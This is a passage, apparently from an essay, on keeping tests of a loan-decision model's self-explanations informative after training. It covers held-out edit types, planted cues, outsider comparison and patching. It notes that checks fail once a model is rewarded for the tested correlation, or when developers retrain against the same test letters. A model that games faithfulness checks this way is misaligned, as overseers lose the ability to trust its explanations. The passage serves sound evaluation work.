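Some tests still provide evidence after this training, such as asking about covering letters when the model trained only on edits to income and loan size. Karvonen and colleagues' results on planted cues are convincing because the models had trained on other kinds of edit. Comparing the model with a trained outsider also still works, and so does patching, provided that nobody has rewarded the model for a high correlation. If a colleague now predicts the model better even without its explanations, the model's decisions may only have become simpler.

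These tests stay independent only if developers don't use the results to guide training. If the bank's developers see a poor score on covering letters, retrain the model and test it again on the same letters, they are choosing models by that score, even though no letter appears in the training data. After a few rounds, the officer will need new letters for the test.
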